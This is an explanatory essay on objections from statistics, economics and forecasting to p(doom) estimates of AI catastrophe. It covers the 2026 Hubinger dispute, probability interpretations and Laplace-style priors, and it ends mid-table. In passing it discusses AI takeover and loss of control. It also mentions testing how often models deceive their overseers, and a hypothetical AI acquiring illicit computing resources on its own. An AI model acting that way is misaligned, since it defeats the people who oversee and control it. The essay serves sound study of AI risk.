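# Objections from Statistics, Economics and Forecasting to Arguments about AI Risk

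## What does it mean to say AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term seems to have started on an internet forum in 2009. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, when several well-known AI scientists began to warn publicly about the technology they had helped build. People who argue that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity often give such a probability, or base their argument on a model or an extrapolated trend. Economists, computer scientists, forecasting researchers and other quantitative critics have objected to how people arrive at these numbers. The disagreement became front-page news in September 2026.

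### The September 2026 dispute

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, under human control.

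Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people saw the post as either a blunder or an advertisement. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had accused the industry of "doom trolling" earlier in the year. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied to such charges that the researchers were simply scared. Wright (2026) reported both sides in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* and found some truth in Newport's accusation.

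Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison explains much of the public reaction, since almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane. But an aircraft engineer who gave such odds would have test flights and accident records to support them, and Hubinger had nothing similar. Axios also noted that inside an AI laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

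### What the figure leaves open

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost nothing to near certainty. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes low-end forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. The estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they answer different questions under one name. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates also cover different periods, which are not always stated. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, report that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, puts the risk at 10–20% within three decades, but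 other reports of the same figure omit the time limit.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom" | none reported | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, earlier | about 80% | existential risk | none reported | Wright |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70% | "doom" | none reported | Wright |
| Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI | 5–50% | "doom" | none reported | Wright |
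| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | three decades | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | all humans killed | ten years | Axios |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | below 5% | AI kills a billion or so people | 2050 | Harford |

Hubinger's two figures differ by a factor of about eight, but they don't necessarily conflict. In this literature, existential risk covers any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, including a world where people survive but AI systems hold the power. The earlier figure also had no ten-year limit.

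One person's estimates of AI risk can vary widely depending on the outcome in question. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, including 15% for takeover by systems that humans themselves build. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows this breakdown in diagrams. Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that period. A journalist could fairly have quoted 22%, 20% or 46% as his p(doom). Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and should be treated as having only half a significant figure.

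The looser definitions have drawn complaints of their own. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what outcome could possibly be similarly bad, and set p(doom) against a standard way of breaking up a risk:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. A takeover that leaves most people alive and one that kills everybody can have the same H but very different V, and a single percentage does not show the difference. Some writers avoid this problem by defining the outcome strictly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, counts only extinction. A team at the research organization RAND did the same, and one of its members explained in Scientific American that even the collapse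 of society would not have qualified.

The meaning of a 10% chance depends heavily on the deadline. If the risk were the same every year, which is unrealistic, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, 4% over four years and 27% over thirty. On the same assumption, Hinton's 10–20% over three decades would be about 3.5–7% over one decade, well below Hubinger's figure, although the two estimates sound similar. Reporters have sometimes confused the deadlines. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gave 2030 as Coxon's deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but changed it to "by 2030" a few lines later.

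A forecaster also has to assume something about what people will do. Hubinger stated no condition, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added "without proper safeguards". LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, quotes Coxon telling the BBC of a "strong chance" that everyone dies if the present rate of progress does not slow. These are conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that something else happens, and they can differ greatly from the unconditional figure. Christiano raised the 15% to about 50% for a world that makes no effort at all to prevent takeover, while doubting that "no effort" describes a coherent alternative.

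Two people can agree on the overall probability of doom but disagree about whether policy can reduce it. Suppose an optimist about regulation thinks the chance of doom is 50% if governments and companies do nothing and 5% if they act seriously, and gives an 80% chance that they will act. The optimist's overall figure is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. A fatalist who thinks that no human response makes any difference may also say 14%, but only the optimist has a reason to campaign for regulation.

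### Frequencies, degrees of belief and priors

Even when the outcome, date and condition are settled, "10%" can mean two things. It can be a frequency, which is how often something happened in a set of cases. Shendruk's example is the risk of dying in a plane crash, for which analysts have more than a century of aviation records. Or it can be a degree of belief, also called a subjective probability, which is how strongly someone expects something given what they know. There are no past cases of AI killing everyone to count, so every p(doom) is a degree of belief.

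Degrees of belief are less exotic than they sound. Spiegelhalter, in *Make Smarter Decisions in an Unpredictable World*, explains them with a coin. Before the toss, most people put the chance of heads at 50%. Spiegelhalter, an emeritus professor of statistics at Cambridge, then tosses the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. People hesitate, and eventually say fifty-fifty. Chance has now left the matter, since the coin has already landed, and their 50% describes only their own ignorance. Spiegelhalter, who has seen the coin, would give a different number for the same event without either party making a mistake. (Sometimes it has two heads, in which case Spiegelhalter knew the answer before the toss.)

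Governments act on such numbers. In 2011 several American teams estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan, and their answers ranged from 30–40% to 80–90%. President Obama treated the chance as roughly even and approved the raid. A degree of belief can therefore be useful even when informed people disagree widely about it. Those teams, however, had intelligence about one building to weigh, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that no comparable evidence supports a number for AI extinction.

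Two more terms come up constantly. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases. A prior is the probability that a person assigns before taking the evidence at hand into account, and a base rate is often a good place to get one. The rule for moving from a prior to a new probability is Bayes' theorem, which for a hypothesis H and evidence E reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

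Suppose 20 of every 1,000 trucks in a garage's records have a cracked axle. This base rate of 2% is a sensible prior for the next truck that comes in. That truck makes a knocking noise, and so do 90% of trucks with a cracked axle and 10% of trucks without one. Among 1,000 trucks, 18 of the 20 with a cracked axle knock, and so do 98 of the other 980. Of the 116 that knock, 18 have a cracked axle, so the probability that this truck has one rises from 2% to about 16%.

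A garage can use its repair records to estimate how likely a knocking noise is to mean a particular fault. For AI catastrophe, people must judge both the prior probability and how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over the other, and the prior can affect the result far more than the evidence does. Suppose two people agree that a piece of news is nine times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If one starts at 0.1% and the other at 10%, the news raises their estimates to about 0.9% and 50%, which still differ by a factor of more than fifty even though both people interpreted the evidence in the same way.

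Some researchers have tried to base the prior on history. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected sets of past events that an AI takeover or extinction might resemble, calculated how often the bad outcome occurred in each, and invited readers to adjust the resulting priors by intuition.

### Three kinds of claim, and a warning without a number

Critics attack three different things, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. One is a personal estimate like Hubinger's ten percent, in which an informed person reports a belief without showing how they reached it. Hinton, who gives such numbers, told CNN that anyone who does so is making "a wild guess". Hinton has also called 10% "not unreasonable" while saying that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate.

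Other numbers come from a model. The author lists the steps that would have to happen for catastrophe to follow, gives each a probability and multiplies them. This is better than a bare number because readers can inspect the assumptions, but the probabilities still depend on judgment. Decimal places don't make an estimate reliable either. The essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives a figure about five times the 3.38% its author had published just over a year earlier.

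The third target is an extrapolated trend. Researchers measure an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. If a horizon of eight hours doubled every four months, it would reach a working month of 160 hours after a little over four doublings, or about seventeen months. Such a calculation gives a date for a capability. Deriving a probability of disaster from that date requires further premises about what the capable system would do. Critics of trend models mostly dispute the curve and don't address those premises.

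Some warnings give no number, so they can't be accused of false precision. Coxon's "strong chance" is one example. Christiano gave another on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, the week of Hubinger's post. According to Axios, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will "permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die.

Such warnings have a different weakness, their vagueness, and Spiegelhalter gives the classic example. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success. In the report that reached President Kennedy, this became "a fair chance of success". Kennedy approved the landing, which failed completely, and the planners later regretted their vagueness. British intelligence now ties its vocabulary to numbers, so that "likely" means between 55% and 75%. Coxon gave no such range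 for "strong chance". One listener may take it to mean 10%, which is a great deal when everyone's life is at stake, and another may take it to mean 70%. This is a problem for critics who want p(doom) figures withdrawn, because the words that replace a number can mislead just as badly.

### Who the critics are

The objections are largely statistical, but few come from statisticians. Computer scientists and software engineers make up the largest group, which includes Narayanan, Kapoor, Newport, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers any such estimate a wild guess, and the engineers Bryan Cantrill and Jake Gold. Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) responds directly to Hubinger. Among economists, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson had been active in the dispute for years before Harford joined it. The best-known physicist is a computational physicist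 who writes under the name titotal and has criticized models of AI timelines in detail. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has long pressed experts for predictions precise enough to score, and he helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

That makes six computer scientists or engineers, three economists, one physicist and one forecasting researcher. This rough tally of prominent names leaves out journalists, such as Wright and Shendruk, and people who are undecided, such as Gowers.

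At most one working statistician, Spiegelhalter, counts as an objector, and only in part. Andrew Gelman, Cosma Shalizi and Michael Jordan, who would be natural participants, played no visible part in the September dispute. Neither did Jessica Hullman or Ben Recht, computer scientists whose work is close to statistics. In a review of Spiegelhalter's book *The Art of Uncertainty*, Bright (2025) quotes him defending subjective probability against economists who held that some futures can't be given a probability. But the book also has a chapter on "deep uncertainty", where people do not understand their circumstances well and are unwilling to assign probabilities. According to the summary in Huxley's *THE ART OF UNCERTAINTY*, Spiegelhalter's example is the state of AI 25 years from now.

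## Can an event that has never happened have a probability?

Some critics argue that a percentage for the risk of extinction from AI is meaningless because there are no past cases to count. Others accept that it has meaning but deny that anyone has good grounds for choosing one figure over another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of this second objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not rely on forecasts of extinction from AI.

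### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. People tend not to ask for it when the forecast is about AI. Most risk figures come from some sound method, so people trust a number even when it is only a guess. A forecaster can try to persuade a skeptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for human extinction from AI.

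Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, but the choice matters more for some events than for others. It hardly matters for a coin toss. For car accidents, the estimate might shift by 20% depending on the records chosen, which insurers can tolerate. Political events leave much more room for choice. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015 but could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters do useful work on such questions. They think extinction caused by AI is far more unusual, and that the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, give no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence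 or lose control of it.

A good enough theory can give a probability to an event that has never happened. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this works because the system is purely physical. The course of AI depends on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much shakier than those for asteroids, and the estimates don't cover loss of control.

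Estimates of asteroid risk also differ widely. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, Stern (2023) cites a calculation from the moon's record of impacts that puts the chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates it at 1 in 1 million. This 300-fold difference matters little because both probabilities are tiny. It would matter much more for AI, where dividing Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 by 300 would reduce an urgent risk to a remote one of 1 in 3,000.

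That leaves personal judgment. Forecasters who rely on it offer their track record in place of an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that judgment still has to draw on cases or theory, even if the forecaster can't spell them out, and that no track record could reveal skill at forecasting an event as rare as extinction. Judgments also differed widely in a 2022 tournament, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another about extinction risks. The high-end estimate among AI experts was still at least a hundred times the low-end estimate among superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions.

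They do not object to researchers making such forecasts or to companies using them. But a government that restricts people's freedom, unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby, owes people a reason that a reasonable person could not simply reject. In a note on the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long defended probabilities for unique events, they "largely agree" that such probabilities are legitimate in principle. Their argument is empirical, so better evidence could defeat it.

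### The objection in 2026

Hubinger's ten percent estimate revived the argument in a more popular form. Shendruk complained that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Gold compared AI with COVID, where epidemiologists could draw on studies of populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold grants that numbers help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but worries that most of the public will hear "10%" from the head of a research team and assume that an expert has estimated something.

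Harford asks what the forecast is for. Tetlock tests experts by setting a deadline and waiting. That method is of little use for testing a prediction that everyone will die. People also make forecasts for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. When Louis XI of France was planning to execute a court astrologer and asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, a prediction he made to stay alive.

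Even an accurate forecast can be useless. Harford tells of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. They may have got the total right, but they gave no serious thought to whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to begin talking about how to regulate AI or prevent a catastrophe.

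This criticism would apply even to a well-founded p(doom), because a figure of 10% alone doesn't show how AI would kill people or what might stop it. But the mainframe planners' mistake was to forecast the wrong quantity. A numerical forecast of the share of computing done on small machines would have served them well.

### What a one-off probability could mean

Statisticians have argued for about a century over what any probability means. The frequency account defines probability by counting cases, so it has no obvious way to assign one to an event that can happen only once. A weather forecaster's "70% chance of rain tomorrow" raises the same difficulty, since there is only one tomorrow. The usual solution is to count across many forecasts, so that the figure is good if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster says 70%. Hubinger's estimate can likewise be grouped with everything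 else to which Hubinger would give 10%.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, independently developed the betting account of probability around 1930. In its simplest form, your probability for an event is the price you consider fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If you would pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain tomorrow and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain, a bookmaker can sell you both for $1.20, and you will collect $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and *Cooking the Dutch Books* explains that people whose beliefs break the laws of probability are vulnerable to one. But the only requirement is that a person's probabilities be consistent, so someone who puts extinction from AI at 99% and someone who puts it at 0.001% can both meet it.

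Extinction is also awkward to bet on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, some philosophers object that the fair price of a ticket measures the chance that the event happens and someone pays the prize. Nobody will pay out after extinction, so the ticket is worthless even to a person who is certain extinction will happen. One way around this is for a skeptic to pay the pessimist $100 today, and for the pessimist to repay a larger sum in ten years if the world is still there. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% should agree to repay up to $111, and one who puts it at 0.1% should agree to only $100.10. The difference is about 1% a year, and the risk of an ordinary default could easily outweigh it.

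In the autumn of 2026, Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with a wager on the result. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He shares Alexander's respect for bets, but thinks they should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker wins over an audience. A bet on P(doom) would also fail that test, at least for someone betting on doom, who could not confirm the outcome or collect the winnings.

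De Finetti opened his *Theory of Probability* by stating that probability does not exist, and statisticians still disagree about what follows from this. In *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), Spiegelhalter argues that almost every probability outside quantum physics is constructed from judgment and doubtful assumptions. A temperature forecast can be checked against a thermometer, but no instrument measures the "true" chance of rain. The same goes for the probabilities in a clinical trial, which depend on assumptions about the patients that are never quite true. Spiegelhalter concludes that it is often useful to act as if probabilities existed. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects that this turns probability into a convenient fiction. On Costa's reading, De Finetti denied only that probabilities exist in nature, as masses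 do, and regarded the rules of probability as the logic that any consistent believer must follow. The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further and held that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability.

Gelman (2025), in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*, wonders why Spiegelhalter singles out probability as something that doesn't exist. Straight lines and angles don't exist either, since no triangle drawn on the curved Earth has angles that add up to exactly 180 degrees. They are parts of models, which people use to make predictions and correct when the predictions fail.

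If every probability is a judgment, it may seem odd that repetition matters at all. De Finetti supplied the explanation. Suppose you watch a series of trials that could go on indefinitely, and you think the order of the results carries no information. De Finetti proved that you must then reason as if each trial had the same unknown chance of success, θ, and as if you held a spread of opinion F about what θ is. Your probability for any particular sequence with k successes in n trials is

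P(sequence) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ)

With enough trials, the evidence outweighs the opinions people started with. Suppose one person thinks a new machine fails 10% of the time, about as firmly as if they had seen one failure in ten runs. Another says 50%, about as firmly as if they had seen one failure in two. They then watch 1,000 runs with 200 failures. Adding these to the imaginary runs gives 201/1,010 for the first person and 201/1,002 for the second, so their estimates are now 19.9% and 20.1%, even though both began as pure judgment. Estimates of the probability of human extinction can't converge in this way, because the number of observed extinctions will be zero for as long as anyone is alive to make an estimate.

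The objection that such a probability is meaningless therefore holds only on the strictest frequency account, under which the odds that American analysts gave for bin Laden's hiding place would also be meaningless. On every other account, a p(doom) of 10% has a definite meaning, but there is no long run of results to bring people with different starting points into agreement.

### The case for using numbers anyway

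*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) defends one-off probabilities mainly on the grounds that verbal descriptions of likelihood are worse. Alexander imagines experts reporting that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though Pluto would take enormous luck and Andromeda would take new physics. Alexander argues that a language with enough phrases to distinguish these cases would be a clumsy percentage scale.

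Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that listeners understand the scale. They report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for a p(doom) of roughly 0.015% or less, about a thousand times lower. But the episode can also support Alexander, because had Khan not given a number, she and her critics could have called themselves optimists for years without noticing how far apart they were.

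Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. If the team gives a president's impeachment a 17% chance, that number has properties that 38% lacks. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on the team's figures would do better over the years than one who picked figures at random. Alexander writes that anyone who refuses to call this a probability can call it a "shmrobability", provided they use it in the same way. This is a strong answer to the complaint about meaning but a much weaker one to the complaint about evidence, because Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions that had answers. Alexander's own estimate of a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 uses the same scale but is not backed by the same record.

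In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) mocks Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, one in five to one in three, by noting that they are higher than a prediction market's odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison makes sense only if an extinction can have odds in the way a nomination can. Pinker adds that Alexander has given no dates, though the 2024 essay attaches the year 2100 to the 20% figure.

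A probability does not have to show how much evidence lies behind it. Alexander describes a coin known to be fair, a coin with an unknown bias, and a process known only to have two arbitrarily labeled outcomes. The right answer is 50% in each case, because a probability describes the balance between the outcomes. People should ask about the evidence separately, since it determines how the probability should change later. After ten heads in a row, someone certain that the coin is fair would still give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, while someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely would give it 11/12, or about 92%.

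Alexander goes too far in claiming that a person with no knowledge at all of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard counterexample, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot and we want the chance that the next cube has a side of six inches or less. The answer is 1/2 if every length is equally likely. It is 1/4 if every face area is equally likely, since such a cube has a face of at most a quarter of a square foot, and 1/8 if every volume is. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one of these answers. Similarly, treating the possible outcomes of AI as equally likely gives 50% if they are "AI destroys humanity" and "it doesn't", but a third if they are "AI destroys humanity", "AI rules humanity" and "AI does neither". Little in Alexander's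 case depends on this claim, because he immediately adds that we do know relevant things. Most technologies don't destroy the world, and AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

Molly Hickman, who worked on the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that a good forecast is worth tracking because it changes. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on February 11. Commentators disagreed widely in those weeks, and one confidently wrote, two weeks before the invasion, that it would not happen. This is good evidence that crowds can forecast an unusual event. But forecasters could see troops massing on the border, wars are common, and the answer came within eleven weeks.

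Hickman's other example concerns AI directly. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Hickman used numbers to show how differently the two people see the world, but the numbers also show that the first person's estimates are inconsistent. If an attack has a 1% chance and would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand, the risk beforehand must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times what the first person claimed to believe. A bookmaker could exploit this inconsistency, and nobody would have found it if the person had said "negligible"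 before the attack and "somewhat worried" after it.

Aryeh Englander raised a shorter objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but he asks how they can know this if forecasts are as unreliable as they argue. Their partial answer is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a sound principle of government, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. They also cannot cite the fact that no technology has wiped out humanity so far, because their reasoning rules out arguments from past cases. Anyone who accepts that reasoning has to reject a confident estimate of 0.01% as well as Hubinger's 10%.

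### Giving a range

Someone who finds the evidence too thin for a single figure might say "between 0.1% and 20%". The theory of imprecise probability gives such a range an exact meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that a set of probability functions represents the person's beliefs. The set is like a committee whose members each hold precise, consistent opinions. The range runs from the lowest probability any member gives the event to the highest, and each member updates on new evidence by Bayes' theorem.

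The standard illustration is an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are their probabilities for the three colors, the first choice implies r > b. The second implies b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. A committee can fit both if its members all put red at one-third but give figures for blue that range from zero to two-thirds, because people who dislike unknown odds avoid the bets on which the members disagree.

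Ranges would distinguish Alexander's fair coin from his mystery process, because the coin would get exactly 50% and the process would get a much wider range. Some philosophers think the evidence can require a range. Mark Kaplan argues that a person who settles on a precise number without the evidence for it is "not giving evidence its due".

Someone still has to choose the ends of a range, here 0.1% and 20%, and they need as much support as a single figure does. A range can also widen as evidence comes in. Evidence that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not would raise the low end from 0.1% to 0.9% and the high end from 20% to 69%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 68.

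The philosopher Adam Elga has a sharper objection to using a range instead of a single probability. Suppose your range for some claim is 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses you $10 if the claim is true and pays you $15 if it is false, followed at once by a second bet with the payoffs reversed. At a probability of 80%, you would expect to lose $5 on the first bet, and at 10%, you would expect to lose $7.50 on the second. You could therefore defend declining each bet, even though taking both would guarantee you $5. Defenders of imprecise probability have proposed decision rules that avoid this result, but philosophers still dispute whether those rules make sense.

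### Why the evidence doesn't settle it

A technical essay from 2026 accepts Bayesian reasoning completely and still denies that unprecedented catastrophes have what its author calls a canonical probability. A probability is canonical if the available evidence pushes every reasonable scientific framework toward roughly the same figure. The argument depends on Bayes' theorem in its odds form, where H₁ and H₂ are rival theories and E is the evidence:

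P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one theory predicts that advanced AI will deceive its makers and take over, and another predicts that institutions will keep it under control. If both lead us to expect the AI progress we have seen so far, the ratio is close to 1, so that progress barely changes anyone's odds. More data of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, and some findings may even widen it. For example, a new model that discovers many software flaws could raise one side's estimate of the risk and lower the other's.

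In reply, a reader imagined a planet that no meteor has ever struck, whose inhabitants see a moon-sized rock heading for them. They have no past cases, but they can work out what will happen. The author agreed, because the inhabitants know the mechanism and each new sighting of the rock bears on the answer. So a lack of precedent doesn't by itself prevent a forecast. People disagree about AI because they disagree about which mechanisms are at work, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of a theory.

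The essay also has a point about meaning, but only against the looser definitions of doom. No finite stretch of history could confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might always recover later. Hubinger's definition avoids this problem because it counts only extinction and has a deadline.

The essay's case about evidence is weaker than its mathematics suggests, because it assumes a likelihood ratio of 1. Theories of how AI might go wrong make different predictions about systems researchers can test today, for instance about how often a trained model deceives its overseers. If each year's findings favored one theory by only 1.5 to 1, ten years of them would multiply the odds by about 58, and a person who began at 0.1% would end above 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about evidence therefore holds only in a narrower form. Relevant evidence about AI catastrophe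 exists, but so far it has been too weak, or too open to rival readings, to move an informed person away from either 0.1% or 20%.

The essay proposes that the two camps agree in advance on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way each event should move their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. Hickman also thinks that much of the value of these forecasts comes from identifying the precursors. The camps need to agree on both points, because a camp that regards an event as a harmless accident would see no reason to change its estimate when it happened.

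## Where do the starting probabilities and comparisons come from?

If the evidence about AI is too weak to move an informed person away from either 0.1% or 20%, most of the disagreement must come from people's starting probabilities, or priors. Some people choose a prior using a mathematical rule meant to express ignorance. Others look for past cases that resemble the event and count how often those ended badly. The most carefully worked-out prior in the AI literature combines both methods. It concerns when human-level AI will arrive rather than whether it will kill anyone, but anyone who estimates the danger faces the same choices.

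### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Nobody should be certain of tomorrow's sunrise after seeing three, even though the sun rose on 100% of those mornings. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any sunrise is observed.

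The same reasoning works for something that has never happened. Let p be the unknown chance that a project succeeds in any one year. A given value of p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so after n failures Bayes' theorem weights each value of p by that amount. The chance of success next year is the weighted average of p:

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

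This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the same answer as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a success and one with a failure, and then taking the fraction of successes.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson wrote the report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so the years 1957 to 2020 make 64 failures, and the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 also fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

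65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves a chance of about 20% that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

Davidson does not believe this figure. A person using the rule in 1956, with no failures on record, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The rule does not account for the fact that ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year. Its result also depends on the length of each attempt. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

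The repair is to replace Laplace's 1/2 with a first-year probability f that the user chooses. Laplace's two imaginary years become 1/f imaginary years, just one of which was a success. After n real failures, the chance of success next year is

1 / (n + 1/f)

and, after the same cancellation as before, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

With 64 failures and sixteen years to go, the probability is 16 / (79 + 1/f). Using the same historical record each time, setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's 20% again, 1/100 gives 9%, 1/300 gives 4%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

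When f is small, the estimate depends mostly on f and changes little with the record of past failure. At f = 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. Leaving those years out, as if AI research were just beginning, would raise the estimated chance of success within sixteen years from 4.2% to 5.1%.

### Where f comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose f. The table shows the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 under the value of f that each class suggests.

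| Comparison | Suggested f | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
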